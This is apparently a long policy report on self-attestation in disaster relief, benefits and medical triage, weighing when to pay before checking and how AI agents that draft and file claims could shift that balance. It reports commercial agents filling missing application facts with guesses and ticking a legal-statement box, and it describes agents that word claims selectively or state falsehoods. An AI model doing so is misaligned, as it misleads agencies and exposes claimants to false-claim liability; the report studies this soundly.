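# Self-attestation in aid and triage, and what automated claims do to it

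## What self-attestation is and who relies on it

Self-attestation, or self-certification, is a claimant's own statement that they meet a condition, which an institution accepts without proof when it decides. The claimant is the person who needs the help, even if someone else or a program prepares the claim. Governments rely on such statements in disaster relief, unemployment benefits and emergency cash aid. Medical services rely on them whenever a nurse or an ambulance dispatcher acts on what a caller describes. Checking first would take time and staff, and it would shut out some people who qualify but cannot prove it.

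In the United States, a cook whose restaurant has flooded can apply for Disaster Unemployment Assistance, a federal benefit for people who lose their work in a major disaster and cannot get ordinary unemployment benefits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disaster Unemployment Assistance* (2020), she has 30 days from the public announcement of the program to apply to her state's agency. She states where she worked and what she earned, and the agency must immediately set her weekly amount based on that statement. She gets what the state's ordinary unemployment scheme would have paid her or, if she worked full time, at least half the state's average weekly benefit. She then claims each week, for up to 26 weeks after the president declares the disaster.

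The cook has 21 days from applying to send documents that back up her statement. If she can prove the job but not the wages, the agency resets her payment to the minimum, and raises it again if she finds her tax return in time. If she sends nothing to prove the job, she becomes ineligible, the weeks already paid count as overpaid, and the agency must consider whether she committed fraud. Most applicants can therefore rely on their own word for only three weeks. For the few whose jobs left no reliable record, the agency decides on an affidavit, a sworn written statement, so their own word remains the only evidence.

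### Statements, documents, inspections and records

Instead of taking a claimant's word, an institution can ask for documents, send an official to look, or check the claim against records held by employers, banks, tax offices or other agencies. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency, for example, verifies that an applicant owned a damaged home through an inspection, an automated search of public records, or documents the applicant submits (FEMA, 2023).

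Requiring documents leaves most of the work to the claimant. Australia's payment for income lost in a disaster is a fairly mild case. Services Australia asks for payslips or an employer's letter, but people without them can still file and then phone to discuss their options, according to its *How to claim* page. Inspection moves the work to the agency and makes the claimant wait. After storms hit Indiana in August 2026, Vanessa Williams of Gary applied to FEMA on August 26, saw an inspector a week later and was approved for $3,800 four days after that, according to WBAA's *FEMA aid arrives for some Hoosiers, but others left in limbo* (2026). She had her documents ready and thought the process was quick. By early September FEMA had approved 3,630 of more than 25,000 applications, but the rest included both people who were still waiting and people who may never have qualified.

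Data matching is the fastest of the checks when it works. According to FEMA's *Assistance for Housing and Other Needs*, the agency looks up an applicant's identity in public records and asks for proof only if the search fails. Matching requires that someone has already recorded the fact. A worker paid in cash, or a family that moved in last month, may be telling the truth and still fail to match.

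Rules differ on when agencies may accept a claimant's word. The regulation for the US Children's Health Insurance Program, as reproduced by FindLaw, lets states accept it without any further information. States may also accept the word of an adult in the household or an authorized representative, so the person attesting need not be the person who benefits. Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, takes a middle position. The Code of Federal Regulations requires state agencies to allow self-attestation case by case when documents do not exist or are not reasonably available, as after a natural disaster. This exception does not cover citizenship. In federally funded job training, staff who follow the *WIOA Eligibility Documentation Log* (2020) may use self-attestation only as a last resort, after all practical attempts to get other documents have failed. Even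 then, a form such as Illinois workNet's *Self-Attestation* requires the applicant to sign under penalty of perjury.

### Identity, eligibility and urgency

A single application can contain self-attested claims about identity (who the claimant is), eligibility (whether they meet the condition), and urgency (how great their need is, or how soon they need help compared with others).

For one small payment, FEMA verifies some claims and accepts others on the applicant's word. FEMA's *Serious Needs Assistance* (2025) describes a one-time sum of $770 per household for food, water, infant formula and similar supplies. FEMA has to confirm the applicant's identity and, from an inspection or documents, that the disaster damaged the home. It relies on the applicant's own statement that they are displaced, need shelter or have other emergency costs. In the hardest-hit areas FEMA may pay before any inspection,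 so for a time it also takes the damage partly on trust.

The distinction matters because automation affects each kind of fact differently. If nothing ties a claim to a living person, one operator can use software to invent many claimants and collect their payments. An eligibility claim usually concerns something an official could in principle look up later, such as a job or a lease, so a false claim could still be caught even if software had worded it to fit the rule. Urgency is harder to check because it is a matter of degree, it changes by the hour, and the description is often the only evidence. It is also relative, so when help goes to the worst-off first, one person's stronger account moves someone else down the queue, even if every word of it is true.

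### Where institutions take people's word

Emergency cash and in-kind payments rely on self-attestation because people need the help quickly. California's emergency energy aid has to reach a household as a payment guarantee within 48 hours, or 18 if life is at risk. The California Code of Regulations, title 22, § 100903, therefore lets an applicant who has no papers certify citizenship or immigration status under penalty of perjury and bring proof within 30 days. An applicant who misses the deadline loses future benefits until the proof arrives. This applicant is in a much easier position than the cook, and can attest to a status that Medicaid does not take on trust. Emergency rental aid during the Covid-19 pandemic went further on income. The National Low Income Housing Coalition's *ERA Documentation Chart* shows that local programs could rely on a written statement alone, provided they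 reassessed the household every three months, and a new statement could serve as the reassessment.

Unemployment offices can normally check a claim against employment and wage records, but self-employed people often don't appear in them. When Congress extended benefits to self-employed people in 2020 through Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, applicants certified for themselves that they were out of work for a Covid-related reason.

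Disaster relief relies on both trust and inspection, and the balance changes with policy. In 2024 FEMA stopped asking late applicants for documents supporting their reason for applying late. Under *Amendment to FP 104-009-03, Individual Assistance Program and Policy Guide, Version 1.1*, which Hagmaier (2024) sent to the agency's regional offices, they now explain the delay by telephone or letter. Food aid is moving the other way in some states. In *What does self-attestation mean for SNAP*, Propel, a company that makes an app for people on benefits, warns recipients of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (food stamps) that states that drop self-attestation will ask for pay stubs, rent bills and childcare receipts instead.

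Medical triage, the sorting of patients by how soon they need care, relies on the patient's word for a different reason, which is that the sorting often happens before anyone can examine the patient. A nurse on an advice line can ask follow-up questions but cannot take a pulse, and an online symptom checker has only typed answers. Both take the symptoms and their severity on trust. An emergency dispatcher does the same, though the telephone network usually supplies a number and a rough location. A crew or a doctor can check the account on seeing the patient, but by then the ambulance has already gone to one address instead of another.

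### Errors in both directions

An inclusion error occurs when an institution helps someone who does not qualify. An exclusion error occurs when it fails to help someone who does. Accepting statements tends to increase inclusion errors and reduce exclusion errors, and demanding proof tends to do the reverse.

Institutions do not count the two errors equally. Herd and Moynihan (2020) point out in *Administrative burdens in the time of Covid-19* that US states must report benefits that went to ineligible people, whether through fraud or an honest mistake, but do not have to report systematically how many eligible people got nothing. For food stamps, the paper puts the overpayment rate at 5 to 6 percent and the share of eligible people who go without at about 20 percent. The first figure is a share of benefits and the second a share of people, so they are not directly comparable, but the error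 that states must report looks like the smaller one.

*Arduous and Unequal* (Hawes and Larson, 2025) describes a North Carolina resident who spent hours uploading documents to FEMA after Hurricane Helene and gave up when telephone waits reached two to three hours. It also reports that in some counties the highest-income homeowners received two to three times as much housing aid as those with lower incomes. Costlier homes may explain part of that gap, so it does not isolate the effect of paperwork.

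An improper payment is one the institution should not have made, or one it made in the wrong amount, whether because of fraud, honest error or missing evidence. The term is much wider than fraud, which requires intent to deceive, and also wider than inclusion error. If the cook did lose her job but misses the 21-day deadline, her payments become improper even though the program exists to help people like her.

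A case from 2020 shows how hard it can be to tell these apart afterwards. The Small Business Administration offered pandemic loans and grants to firms that had been in business on January 31 of that year, and took the applicants' word for the date. Its inspector general later compared the claims with the dates on which firms had registered for an employer tax number. According to the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a federal oversight body, 22,706 loans and 45,385 advance grants, together worth nearly $1.1 billion, had gone to applicants who registered on February 1 or later. The committee calls these applicants "potentially ineligible". The qualifier is needed because the registration date doesn't distinguish someone who committed fraud by inventing a business from someone who traded for a year before registering and may have qualified all along. The agency could still have used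 the date to decide which claims to check before it paid.

A check after payment can at least be more detailed. Indiana's state relief fund, which offers up to $5,000, had drawn more than 40,000 applications by early September 2026. In *IDHS warns against disaster assistance fraud* (2026), the Indiana Department of Homeland Security reminded survivors that the state may inspect and audit aided property for up to three years and recover the money.

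### What an AI agent can do with a claim

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that can act for a user, for example by gathering facts, writing a claim or filing it. An automated claim is one that software prepares or files, whether or not a person reads it first. Such claims are older than language models. Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?* describes a case from 2015, when the tax program TurboTax began faxing food-stamp applications to state offices for its users and named its maker, Intuit, as the users' authorized representative. States received forms full of stray symbols, and Intuit soon shut the feature down.

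Software can now cover more of the task. According to *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), an agent can watch for programs its user may qualify for, put the rules into plain language and compare them with the user's own data. It can also write the text, work through the website, attach documents, track deadlines and answer follow-up letters. For the cook, that is everything between the flood and the first payment. But in nearly all the cases of suspected agentic flooding (when AI agents cause a surge in requests that strains a service) that Schmitz and colleagues collected, people had a language model write the text and did the rest by hand.

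For *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?*, Propel staff gave two commercial agents, ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork, the details of an invented applicant and asked them to fill in food-stamp forms in California and Florida without submitting them. Both found the right site and the right program. Claude Cowork also pointed out that a bank balance on the form differed from the one in a screenshot. But neither finished within an hour unaided, and both filled gaps with guesses. The testers had not supplied a Social Security number, so ChatGPT Agent wrote that the applicant had none, and Claude Cowork wrote that she had applied for one. Both ticked the box confirming that she had read the legal statement. Propel calls this an exploratory test, not a reproducible evaluation. Products of this kind improve quickly, so the failure to finish is the finding most likely to become outdated.

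An agent can shape a claim in three ways. First, it can help honestly, by finding the program, getting the wages right and meeting the deadline. Nava, which develops software for public services, takes this approach in its *Form-Filling Assistant*, where a caseworker reviews each form, fills in what is missing and submits it. Second, the agent can word the claim selectively. Suppose the cook's employer had told her in July that her job would end in September, and the flood came in August. A claim that the flood closed the restaurant would be true, but it would omit a fact that bears on how many weeks of unemployment the disaster caused. Third, the agent can state something false. It could claim that the cook was working at the restaurant on the day of the flood when she had left in the spring.

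An optimized claim, one worded to score as well as possible under the institution's rules, can belong to any of these, and an official who has only the text often cannot tell which. The answers about the Social Security number were untrue and could have been material on a real application, which would make that application a false claim even though no person had decided to lie.

Unverified claims have stayed usable so far because applying takes effort, most people are reluctant to lie, a later check may catch those who do, and each claim normally comes from one real person. Agents that write and file claims in bulk with little effort could weaken all four safeguards, but they could also help eligible people who used to give up on the paperwork. Institutions can tolerate false claims up to the break-even rate, above which checking first would cost less than paying first. The open questions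 are whether automated claims will push the rate of false claims past that point, and which kinds of help can still be given on a person's word alone.

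## When paying before checking is the better choice

The break-even rate is the rate at which the money lost on false claims equals the cost of checking plus the harm that checks do to honest people.

### The break-even false-claim rate

Suppose an office handles many similar claims. Let q be the share of claims that are false, B the payment, and r the share of wrongly paid money that the office later recovers. Let v be the cost of checking one claim. Let D be the expected harm, in dollars, that the check causes a genuine claimant, either by delaying the money or by leading them to give up the claim.

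If the office pays first, it loses money only on the false claims. Each one costs B, minus the share r that comes back, so the average loss per claim is:

qB(1 − r)

If the office checks first, it spends v on every claim. The genuine claimants, who make up 1 − q of the total, also bear D each. The average cost per claim is:

v + (1 − q)D

This second cost includes no wrong payments, because the calculation assumes that a check catches every false claim. Setting the two costs equal and solving for q gives the break-even false-claim rate:

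q* = (v + D) / (B(1 − r) + D)

Below q*, paying first is cheaper. Above it, checking first is cheaper.

Suppose the payment is $1,000, the office recovers a tenth of what it wrongly pays, a check costs $40, and the expected harm to a genuine claimant is $100. Then q* is 140/1,000, or 14 percent. If 5 percent of claims are false, paying first costs $45 per claim and checking first costs $135. If 30 percent are false, paying first costs $270 and checking first costs $110. These numbers and those in the worked cases below are illustrative.

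Now suppose an automatic search of wage records replaces a caseworker's review. A check costs $5, and the expected harm falls to $20 because the answer comes back quickly. The break-even rate drops to 25/920, or about 2.7 percent.

| Share of claims that are false | Pay first | Check first (v = $40, D = $100) | Check first (v = $5, D = $20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $9 | $139 | $25 |
| 5% | $45 | $135 | $24 |
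| 14% | $126 | $126 | $22 |
| 30% | $270 | $110 | $19 |

Faster checks weaken the case for paying first, even when claimants are as honest as before. An office with a false-claim rate of 5 percent that was right to pay first when checks were slow should check first once they are fast. AI agents could have the same effect by helping claimants provide evidence. If an agent can find and attach pay stubs in a few minutes, requiring them does less harm, and D falls.

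Real checks miss some false claims, and the office loses the same amount on those whether it checks or not. If a check catches only half of the false claims, checking saves half as much, and the break-even rate q* in the first example rises from 14 to about 25 percent. An office should therefore be slower to demand documents that are easy to forge. Recovering more of the wrong payments also favors paying first. If the office in that example got back half of them instead of a tenth, q* would rise from 14 to 23 percent.

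The size of the payment matters more than any of these. The cook from the flooded restaurant can draw Disaster Unemployment Assistance on her own word for 21 days. If she gets $300 a week, paying three weeks on trust puts $900 at risk, and with the same $40 check and $100 of harm, the break-even rate is about 15 percent. Paying all 26 weeks on trust would put $7,800 at risk and lower the break-even rate to about 2 percent. The three-week limit lets the state pay her while she most needs the money and check her claim before most of it has gone out.

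q is hard to estimate because it depends on the policy. People who would file a false claim if nobody looked may not bother if they expect a check, so an office that checks everything and finds few false claims cannot assume it would see equally few if it stopped. q in the formula should be the rate of false claims under paying first, which an office that has always checked has never observed. D is also hard to estimate, because it should include genuine claimants whom the prospect of a check deters from applying, and the office has no record of them.

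### When the money can run out

When a fund is fixed and more people qualify than it can help, the loss from a wrong payment falls on a genuine claimant further down the queue rather than on taxpayers. This was often true of Emergency Rental Assistance, the $46.55 billion program that Congress created during the Covid-19 pandemic to help low-income tenants pay rent and utilities. Aurand, Yae and colleagues (2021), in *Treasury Emergency Rental Assistance Programs in 2021*, surveyed the administrators of local programs. The median program expected to have enough money for 62 percent of the completed applications it would receive.

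Suppose a dollar of rent money is worth two dollars to a family facing eviction, because it prevents a move, a lost job or a change of school. With the numbers from the first example, a wrong payment then costs $1,800 after recoveries instead of $900. The $40 check comes out of the same fund, so it counts as $80. If D stays at $100, the break-even rate is 180/1,900, or about 9.5 percent, down from 14 percent. If recovered money returns only after the fund has closed, it helps nobody in the queue, and the break-even rate is 8.6 percent.

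D may also be smaller when a fund has a queue. If a genuine applicant gives up, the money goes to the next genuine applicant, so the fund helps the same number of families. The family that gave up is still worse off, and may well have needed the money more, since people in crisis find paperwork hardest. But genuine claimants as a group lose less than they would in a program that pays everyone who qualifies. If D were $50, the break-even rate would fall again, to 7 percent.

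Some funds with a fixed sum have no queue of applicants. *Emergency Rental Assistance* (2022), a Government Accountability Office audit, notes that the law guaranteed each state at least $200 million in the first round. Wyoming would have received $42 million based on its population. A false claim in a state with that much to spare probably kept no local tenant from getting help. It could still have deprived a tenant elsewhere of aid, because the Treasury later took back unspent money and moved about $3.1 billion to other programs.

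### Rental aid held up by paperwork

The same program provides some of the best evidence on the drawbacks of checking first. The Treasury sent the money to more than 700 state, local, territorial and tribal governments, which then had to find and approve tenants. At the end of May 2021, five months in, 22 percent of these grantees had paid out nothing from the first round, and all grantees together had spent 7 percent of that round's money (both figures exclude tribal grantees). Meanwhile, tenants were falling further behind on rent.

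GAO read 127 of the improvement plans that grantees had to write when they missed a spending target. In 46 percent of them, the grantee named documentation requirements as an obstacle, and collecting the information needed to decide eligibility was the most common complaint overall. Other problems contributed too. Of the 21 grantees GAO interviewed, 13 said they had too few staff, and others had waited for a local legislature to approve the spending or for landlords to cooperate. Some of these problems make others worse, since an office with too few staff takes longer to process documents.

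The Treasury had made the problem worse at the start. According to Aurand and colleagues, its first guidance, in January 2021, required documents for both income and pandemic hardship. Later versions allowed self-attestation in some cases but left it unclear how far programs could rely on it. In *Accelerating the Utilization of Emergency Rental Assistance*, NCSHA, the association of state housing agencies, asked the Treasury to clarify when a tenant's statement alone was enough.

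Even with permission to accept self-attestation, local programs could still ask for more evidence. In early August the Treasury Department (2021) complained that some programs would not accept self-attestation and that others were demanding documents it did not require. Three weeks later, the Treasury Department's *Treasury Announces Seven Additional Policies to Encourage State and Local Governments* (2021) confirmed that tenants could attest to every condition of eligibility, including income. Twenty of the 21 grantees that GAO interviewed adopted self-attestation in some form.

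Administrators in Kentucky told the Treasury that they had cut processing time in half. They had combined self-attestation with income proxies, which estimate a household's income from other data, such as the average for its neighborhood, so the improvement can't be attributed to self-attestation alone. Aurand and colleagues compared 238 programs over the summer of 2021. Those that adopted self-attestation between June and October spent an average of 34 percent of their allocation from the end of June to the end of September, compared with 25 percent for those that never adopted it.

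That gap probably overstates the effect. Programs that had allowed self-attestation all along spent only 28 percent over the same months, barely more than those that never did. A program that changed its rules in summer 2021 was probably also hiring staff and clearing a backlog while the Treasury threatened to take its money away. Aurand and colleagues call their comparison purely descriptive. They also had to classify programs by their websites, and 30 percent of the administrators in their survey allowed self-attestation without mentioning it online, so the more generous rule didn't help tenants who gave up after reading the website.

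A larger gap in the evidence is that faster spending doesn't show that the money went to eligible households. The GAO warned that self-attestation raised the risk of paying ineligible ones. The Treasury required programs that relied on it to have reasonable fraud controls, but GAO found in February 2022 that the department had no procedure for monitoring whether those controls worked. The Treasury still had not carried out GAO's recommendation that September. The rental program therefore helps explain why D was high but provides almost no information about q. Paying first was quite possibly the right choice, since the alternative was often months of delay for people at risk of eviction, but nobody measured the false-claim rate needed to confirm it.

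### Business loans and the $150,000 line

The Paycheck Protection Program, the largest federal pandemic scheme for small firms, moved in the opposite direction. It first accepted applicants' own claims and later added a document check, which gave researchers an unusually good chance to study the effects of such a check.

The program made loans that firms did not have to repay if they spent the money on wages and certain other costs. Banks and other private lenders handled the applications for a fee. They had little reason to look closely, because the government guaranteed every loan in full and protected lenders that had collected the borrower's attestations. In the second phase, which began in January 2021, a firm could get another loan if its receipts in 2020 had fallen by more than 25 percent from 2019. Firms asking for more than $150,000 had to prove the drop with tax forms, bank statements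 or quarterly accounts, while those asking for $150,000 or less only had to attest to it and keep the documents.

Aman-Rana, Gingerich and Sukhtankar (2023), in *Screen Now, Save Later?*, studied this rule using records of all 11.5 million loans. They split firms that borrowed in both phases into two groups based on the size of the first loan. Firms whose first loan was above $150,000 would normally have faced the document rule the second time, and the others would not. They then compared how much each group changed between the two phases, a method called difference-in-differences. This method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new rule. They found no significant difference between the groups' trends in the months before the rule.

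They could not observe fraud directly, so they counted irregular loans. A loan was irregular if it exceeded the program's maximum for the number of employees the firm reported, or if the firm received more than one loan in a phase. The document rule lowered the probability of a loan above the maximum by 0.5 percentage points and of multiple loans by 0.2 points. These reductions are small because irregular loans were rare, but they equal 63 percent and 100 percent of the respective control group averages.

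The clearest result is that loans in the second phase clustered at and just below $150,000. In the first phase, when that amount had no special meaning, loan sizes were distributed smoothly around it. Firms that had been overpaid in the first phase were about two and a half times as likely as others to move down into the range from $136,000 to $150,000. About 90 percent of the firms with a large and regular first loan asked for more than $150,000 again and supplied the papers. This suggests that the papers were not a serious burden, because honest firms would otherwise have avoided them too.

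Aman-Rana and colleagues estimate that the rule reduced overpayments by $744 million, or $3,551 for each of the 209,482 firms in the affected group. Ignoring later recoveries, the rule was worthwhile if the cost of checking a firm's papers, plus the firm's effort in producing them, came to less than $3,551 per firm. The total was almost certainly lower than that for firms that already had a tax return and bank statements.

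The evidence calls for caution, partly because this working paper has not been peer reviewed. An overpaid loan can result from an honest mistake, and the measure misses a fraudster who registers the same business under several names. The researchers could match only 72 percent of second loans to a first one. The suspect firms stayed in the program and asked for less, so the rule reduced the size of doubtful payments more than the number of doubtful applicants. The paperwork dealt with lost revenue, while the irregularities concerned loan size and duplicate loans, so the firms were probably reacting to the chance that someone would look at their file at all.

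This may apply less to households. The burden was so low because any business that pays taxes must already have records of its income, while a tenant paid in cash may have none. The sums also differ greatly. If a payment is $150,000, a tenth of wrong payments are recovered, and a check costs $200 and does $1,000 of harm to an honest firm, the break-even rate is about 0.9 percent, far below the 14 percent in the $1,000 example. In the University of Virginia's *Pandemic Relief Efforts Help Prove Need for Stricter Applications*, Gingerich called it ironic that people applying for food aid faced stricter screening than businesses asking for $2 million. The formula supports his point, because paying before checking makes most sense for small payments, unless small claims are much more often false than large ones.

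### What the access and integrity views dispute

People who study benefits disagree sharply over self-attestation. One group worries mainly about access for people who qualify, and the other about program integrity (keeping out fraud and error). Much of the disagreement comes from their different beliefs about q, v and D.

On the access view, D is large, officials hardly count it, and q is smaller than public debate suggests. In *What Does the Public Actually Think About the Access-Fraud Tradeoff?*, published in Moynihan's newsletter, Sebastian Jilke and Elizabeth Bell argue that policymakers respond to stories of fraud by adding paperwork and rarely admit that it keeps eligible families out. Like Herd and Moynihan, they point to food stamps. They put fraud, excluding honest errors, at 1 percent or less, and say about 18 percent of eligible households get nothing. Those figures don't show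 that checks cause the shortfall, since some people don't know they qualify and others don't want the help.

Governing's *Why Do We Treat Unemployment Applicants as Potential Criminals?*, an opinion piece from early in the pandemic, adds that D can be high even where nobody asks for a document. Applicants for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance could certify their own eligibility, but the form had to warn them that they could face prosecution for fraud. The rules were also unclear about, for example, whether a parent could claim because she was looking after a child if a relative might have done it instead. The article quotes people online who were afraid of going to jail over a mistake. Their comments are thin evidence of how many people didn't apply, but they identify a real harm that falls most heavily on careful people.

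On the integrity view, good checks have a low v and a low D, and trust lets q rise. Leder-Luis (2025), in *Prioritizing Prevention*, takes his main example from Medicare, the US health insurance program for older and some disabled people. Medicare pays for ambulance rides to kidney dialysis only if a patient cannot travel safely otherwise. Companies were billing for patients who could travel safely without an ambulance, and some paid patients to ride. In 2014 Medicare began phasing in a rule that it would pay for repeated trips only after a doctor documented the need. Spending fell by 68 percent, and the researchers found no drop in dialysis attendance and no rise in hospital stays or deaths. The check cost about $28 million a year to run, and they estimate it would have saved another $4.8 billion if Medicare had started in 2003.

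Leder-Luis is a co-author of that study, which is persuasive partly because the researchers measured harm to patients as well as money saved. The rule also exempted single urgent trips, which kept D low. His other main example, identity checks on unemployment claims, is weaker on this point. He values the hassle to applicants at about $188 million, against $1.8 billion in prevented fraud. But that figure mostly covers the time applicants spent using the app. It seems to leave out the people the access side worries about, those who were eligible but lost their benefits because they could not get through the check. He acknowledges a similar gap for prescription drugs, where prior approval saved $96 per patient a year for about $10 of paperwork, but the researchers could not rule out damage to health.

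The integrity side's fear about q rests largely on Pandemic Unemployment Assistance. *Recalling Pandemic Lessons on “Self-Certifying” Eligibility* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, describes how identity thieves quickly exploited the tick-box form. State agencies named self-certification as the program's greatest weakness. AEI puts the improper payments at more than $100 billion, including federal supplements. This total does not give q, because not every improper payment is a false claim and stolen identities are a separate problem. But even with a generous allowance for both, the program shows that a low false-claim rate under one set of rules can be a poor predictor of the rate under another.

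AEI is less worried about self-attestation in job-training programs, where the Labor Department has encouraged it, because limited funding leaves little risk of similar losses. It objects mainly to bringing the practice back in unemployment benefits. The access side cites Social Security as a program with both low burdens and low fraud. So neither side holds that one policy suits every program. They differ most over what to assume when nobody has measured q or D, which is usually the case.

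They also differ over how much weight each error deserves, which is a question of values that better measurement can't answer. Jilke, Bell and their colleagues at the Better Government Lab, a research group at Georgetown University and the University of Michigan, surveyed 2,250 Americans about this tradeoff. Respondents imagined that asking for fewer documents would let 1,000 more eligible people get benefits, along with some ineligible people. On average, they would accept about 192 ineligible recipients.

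The researchers present this as a sign that the public values access more than politicians assume, and it does show that people will tolerate some wrong payments. But it also implies that the average respondent considers one wrong payment about five times as bad as one eligible person going without, since equal weights would have given an answer of 1,000. In the first example, where a wrong payment costs $900, this weighting puts the harm of losing one genuine claimant at about $173. If a check drives away one genuine claimant in ten and the delay does no other harm, D is only $17, and the break-even rate falls from 14 to about 6 percent. The public's weights would therefore justify checking at a lower rate than many supporters of access would like.

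Route Fifty's *How governments can balance fraud prevention with benefit accessibility* reports a survey in which 1,021 respondents would vote against reducing documentation and 941 would vote for it, though supporters were more often willing to pay extra tax for their choice. Republicans would accept about 3 ineligible recipients per 1,000 when the question concerned "welfare", 16 when it concerned food stamps and 107 when it concerned unemployment insurance. Answers that vary this much with the wording are a poor basis for setting a precise rate. The question was also hypothetical, and nobody knows whether dropping documents in a real program would let in 50 or 500 ineligible people for every 1,000 eligible ones.

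Paying before checking is most valuable in the first weeks of an emergency, when delay does the most harm, but those weeks may also attract the most fraud. The Small Business Administration's *Protecting the Integrity of the Pandemic Relief Programs* (2023) estimates that 86 percent of the fraud in the agency's four main relief programs began in the first nine months. The agency's inspector general, Hannibal Ware, told ABC News that he had argued with officials at the time about how to pay quickly without inviting false claims, and that they had not heeded his warnings. The report credits a later administration with tightening the controls, so the agency had some interest in blaming the early months. More money also went out early. The loan counts and average amounts that Aman-Rana and colleagues report imply that about two-thirds of Paycheck Protection Program lending happened in the first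 phase. If the other programs had a similar pattern, fraud was still more concentrated at the start than the money was.

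## How the effort of applying holds back claims, and what AI agents change

The share of false claims is an input to the break-even formula, and in theory it could be very high. Suppose a charity has money for households that cannot pay their heating bills, and 60 of the 100 households on a street qualify. If everyone wants the money and saying "we qualify" has no downside, all 100 households will say it, and the charity can't tell from their answers which 60 to help.

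### Cheap talk and ordeals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it takes no money or effort and nobody can verify it at the time. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the standard analysis, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that a listener can learn something from cheap talk if the speaker wants roughly the same outcome, but learns less as their interests move apart.

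Suppose each household's need lies somewhere between $0 and $1,000, with every amount equally likely. The charity wants to pay exactly what a household needs, and each household would like $100 more than that. Everyone would inflate an exact figure, so the charity instead asks whether the need is small or large, and pays $150 for "small" and $650 for "large". A household that needs $300 would like $400, which is $250 away from either payment. Households that need less therefore answer "small" and those that need more answer "large". The two payments match the average need in each group, so the charity has no reason to change them. If every household wanted $250 more than it needed, even this question would stop working, because everyone would answer "large".

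Most people who apply for aid would take as much as they could get, so their interests differ from the charity's more than in either example. Their word alone can't separate those who qualify from those who don't. Reluctance to lie and fear of a later check help to separate them. The effort of applying, meaning the time, knowledge, money and distress it takes to make a claim, can help too.

In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982), Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that a tedious procedure that looks like pure waste can be worth imposing if people with little need won't put up with it. Economists now call such a burden an ordeal.

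Suppose a food bank has $6,000 for vouchers but cannot tell which 100 of the 200 households in its area are short of food. If people only have to ask, all 200 ask and each gets $30. If they have to queue for two hours and only 100 do, the food bank can pay each $60. A better-off household whose time is worth $35 an hour would give up $70 to get $60, so it stays away. A poor household whose time is worth $10 an hour gives up $20 and comes out $40 ahead. The queue wastes $2,000 of poor households' time in total, but each still ends up $10 better off than without it.

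A two-hour online form would sort people in the same way if they had to fill it in themselves, but an AI agent can do it for a few cents. How this changes the sorting depends on who has an agent.

| Who spends two hours on the form | Claims | Voucher | Net gain, poor household | Net gain, better-off household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who applies | 100 | $60 | $40 | $0 |
| Nobody, because everyone has an agent | 200 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
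| Only poor households | 200 | $30 | $10 | $30 |
| Only better-off households | 100 | $60 | $60 | $0 |

Poor households do worst when only better-off households have agents, because the poor still spend the two hours applying but no longer get the larger voucher. They do best when an advice charity runs agents for them alone. The first case is at least as likely as the second, because the best agents cost money.

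### Who stays away when applying is hard

All of this assumes that the effort of applying is less of a burden for poor people. A field experiment in Indonesia supports that assumption, with an important qualification. For *Self-Targeting* (2016), Vivi Alatas, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues worked with a government program that pays cash to very poor families, and randomly divided 400 villages into two equal groups. In one group, officials chose which households to assess, as usual, and enrolled those that passed a test based on their assets. In the other, households had to travel to a registration site, wait, sit through an interview and then pass the same asset test.

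Recipients in the villages with applications were poorer, consuming about a fifth less per person than recipients in the other villages. The researchers also made applying harder, for example by moving the site farther away, but found that this did not improve the selection any more.

Alatas and colleagues estimated that most of the richer households stayed at home because they expected to fail the asset test, so even a small effort seemed pointless. The effort deterred them because a check followed it. Suppose the benefit is worth $400 to a household that gives itself a 3 percent chance of passing. Applying is then worth $12, so the household won't apply if it takes $20 of effort. If the program accepts the household's word, the chance of success is close to 100 percent, and $20 of effort no longer deters it. Self-attestation therefore removes much of what made the Indonesian ordeal effective,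 even before anyone uses an agent.

In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li found that making it harder to apply for disability benefits in the United States can also drive away people who qualify. They studied closures of Social Security field offices, where staff help people apply, and compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs later. After a closure, applications fell by 10 percent, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16 percent. If half of all applicants had succeeded before the closure, 100 applications would have led to 50 awards. Afterward there would be 90 applications and 42 awards, or eight fewer awards alongside ten fewer applications. Some of those eight people may have applied without help and filled in the forms badly.

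Losses were largest among people with moderately severe conditions and people with little education. Crowding at the remaining offices seems to have mattered more than the longer journey. Someone in constant pain may be unable to sit through a wait that a healthy person would find only tedious.

The effort of applying screens claimants well when it is light and familiar, and when it is a greater burden, relative to the benefit, for people with less need. It screens them badly when the application requires health, literacy, spare time or paperwork that people in trouble tend to lack. Both can happen in disaster aid. The cook from the flooded restaurant may have more free hours than someone still at work, but she may also have lost her phone, her pay slips and a quiet place to fill in the form.

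### Which burdens an agent removes

Donald Moynihan, Pamela Herd and Hope Harvey sorted the burdens of applying into three kinds in *Administrative Burden* (2015). Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a program exists and whether one qualifies. Compliance costs are the work of filling in forms, gathering documents and meeting deadlines. Psychological costs are the stress, shame and loss of control of dealing with the agency.

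An agent can remove much of the effort of finding out what help exists and how to apply for it. South Korea's government website has an AI assistant that people can ask, in everyday language, about help they don't know the name of. According to ministry figures summarized by the IT company Cognizant in *AI and the future of public services under fiscal pressure* (2026), 54.9 percent of users between March and June 2026 selected a service that the assistant recommended and went on to the application process. The ministry describes a 70-year-old living alone who misspelled a question about what benefits the government offers, and applied for care and employment support on the spot. But most users typed the name of a procedure they already knew, so the 54.9 percent does not show how many people discovered an entitlement. It also does not show how many finished an application or received anything.

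Agents reduce the work of meeting a program's requirements most when that work is writing. They help less when the applicant has to turn up in person or when a required document does not exist. Schmitz and colleagues note that agents can also struggle on websites with complicated logins.

AI agents have a mixed effect on the psychological burden of applying. An agent can follow the progress of a case, repeat its history to each new official and deal with a rejection letter, which spares the claimant some unpleasant hours. It does not relieve the shame some people feel at receiving aid, and it may add a worry, since the claimant is still responsible for what the agent wrote.

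People usually make more requests when doing so takes less effort. When Boston introduced an app for reporting problems such as potholes, reports rose by 33 percent, according to research that Schmitz and colleagues cite. They also cite an estimate by Google researchers that about 1 percent of requests to the company's Gemini model concern dealings with government.

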